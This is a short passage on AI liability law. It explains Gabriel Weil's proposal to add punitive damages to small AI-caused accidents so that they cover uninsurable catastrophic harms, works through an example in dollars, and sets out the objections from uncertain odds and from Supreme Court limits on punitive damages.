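Gabriel Weil, the law professor who criticised the Illinois immunity bill, has proposed using smaller accidents to make up the difference. When an AI system causes a modest injury through a failure that could have been catastrophic, the court would add punitive damages for the catastrophic harm that nobody could have paid for. Suppose a type of failure causes 1,000 accidents costing $1 million each for every one costing $150 billion, and the developer could pay only $50 billion. Spreading the missing $100 billion over the smaller accidents would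 add $100 million to each. A court would have very little evidence for these odds, and if the true ratio were 10,000 to one, the right figure would be $10 million. The US Supreme Court has also indicated that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, and $100 million would be 100 times.
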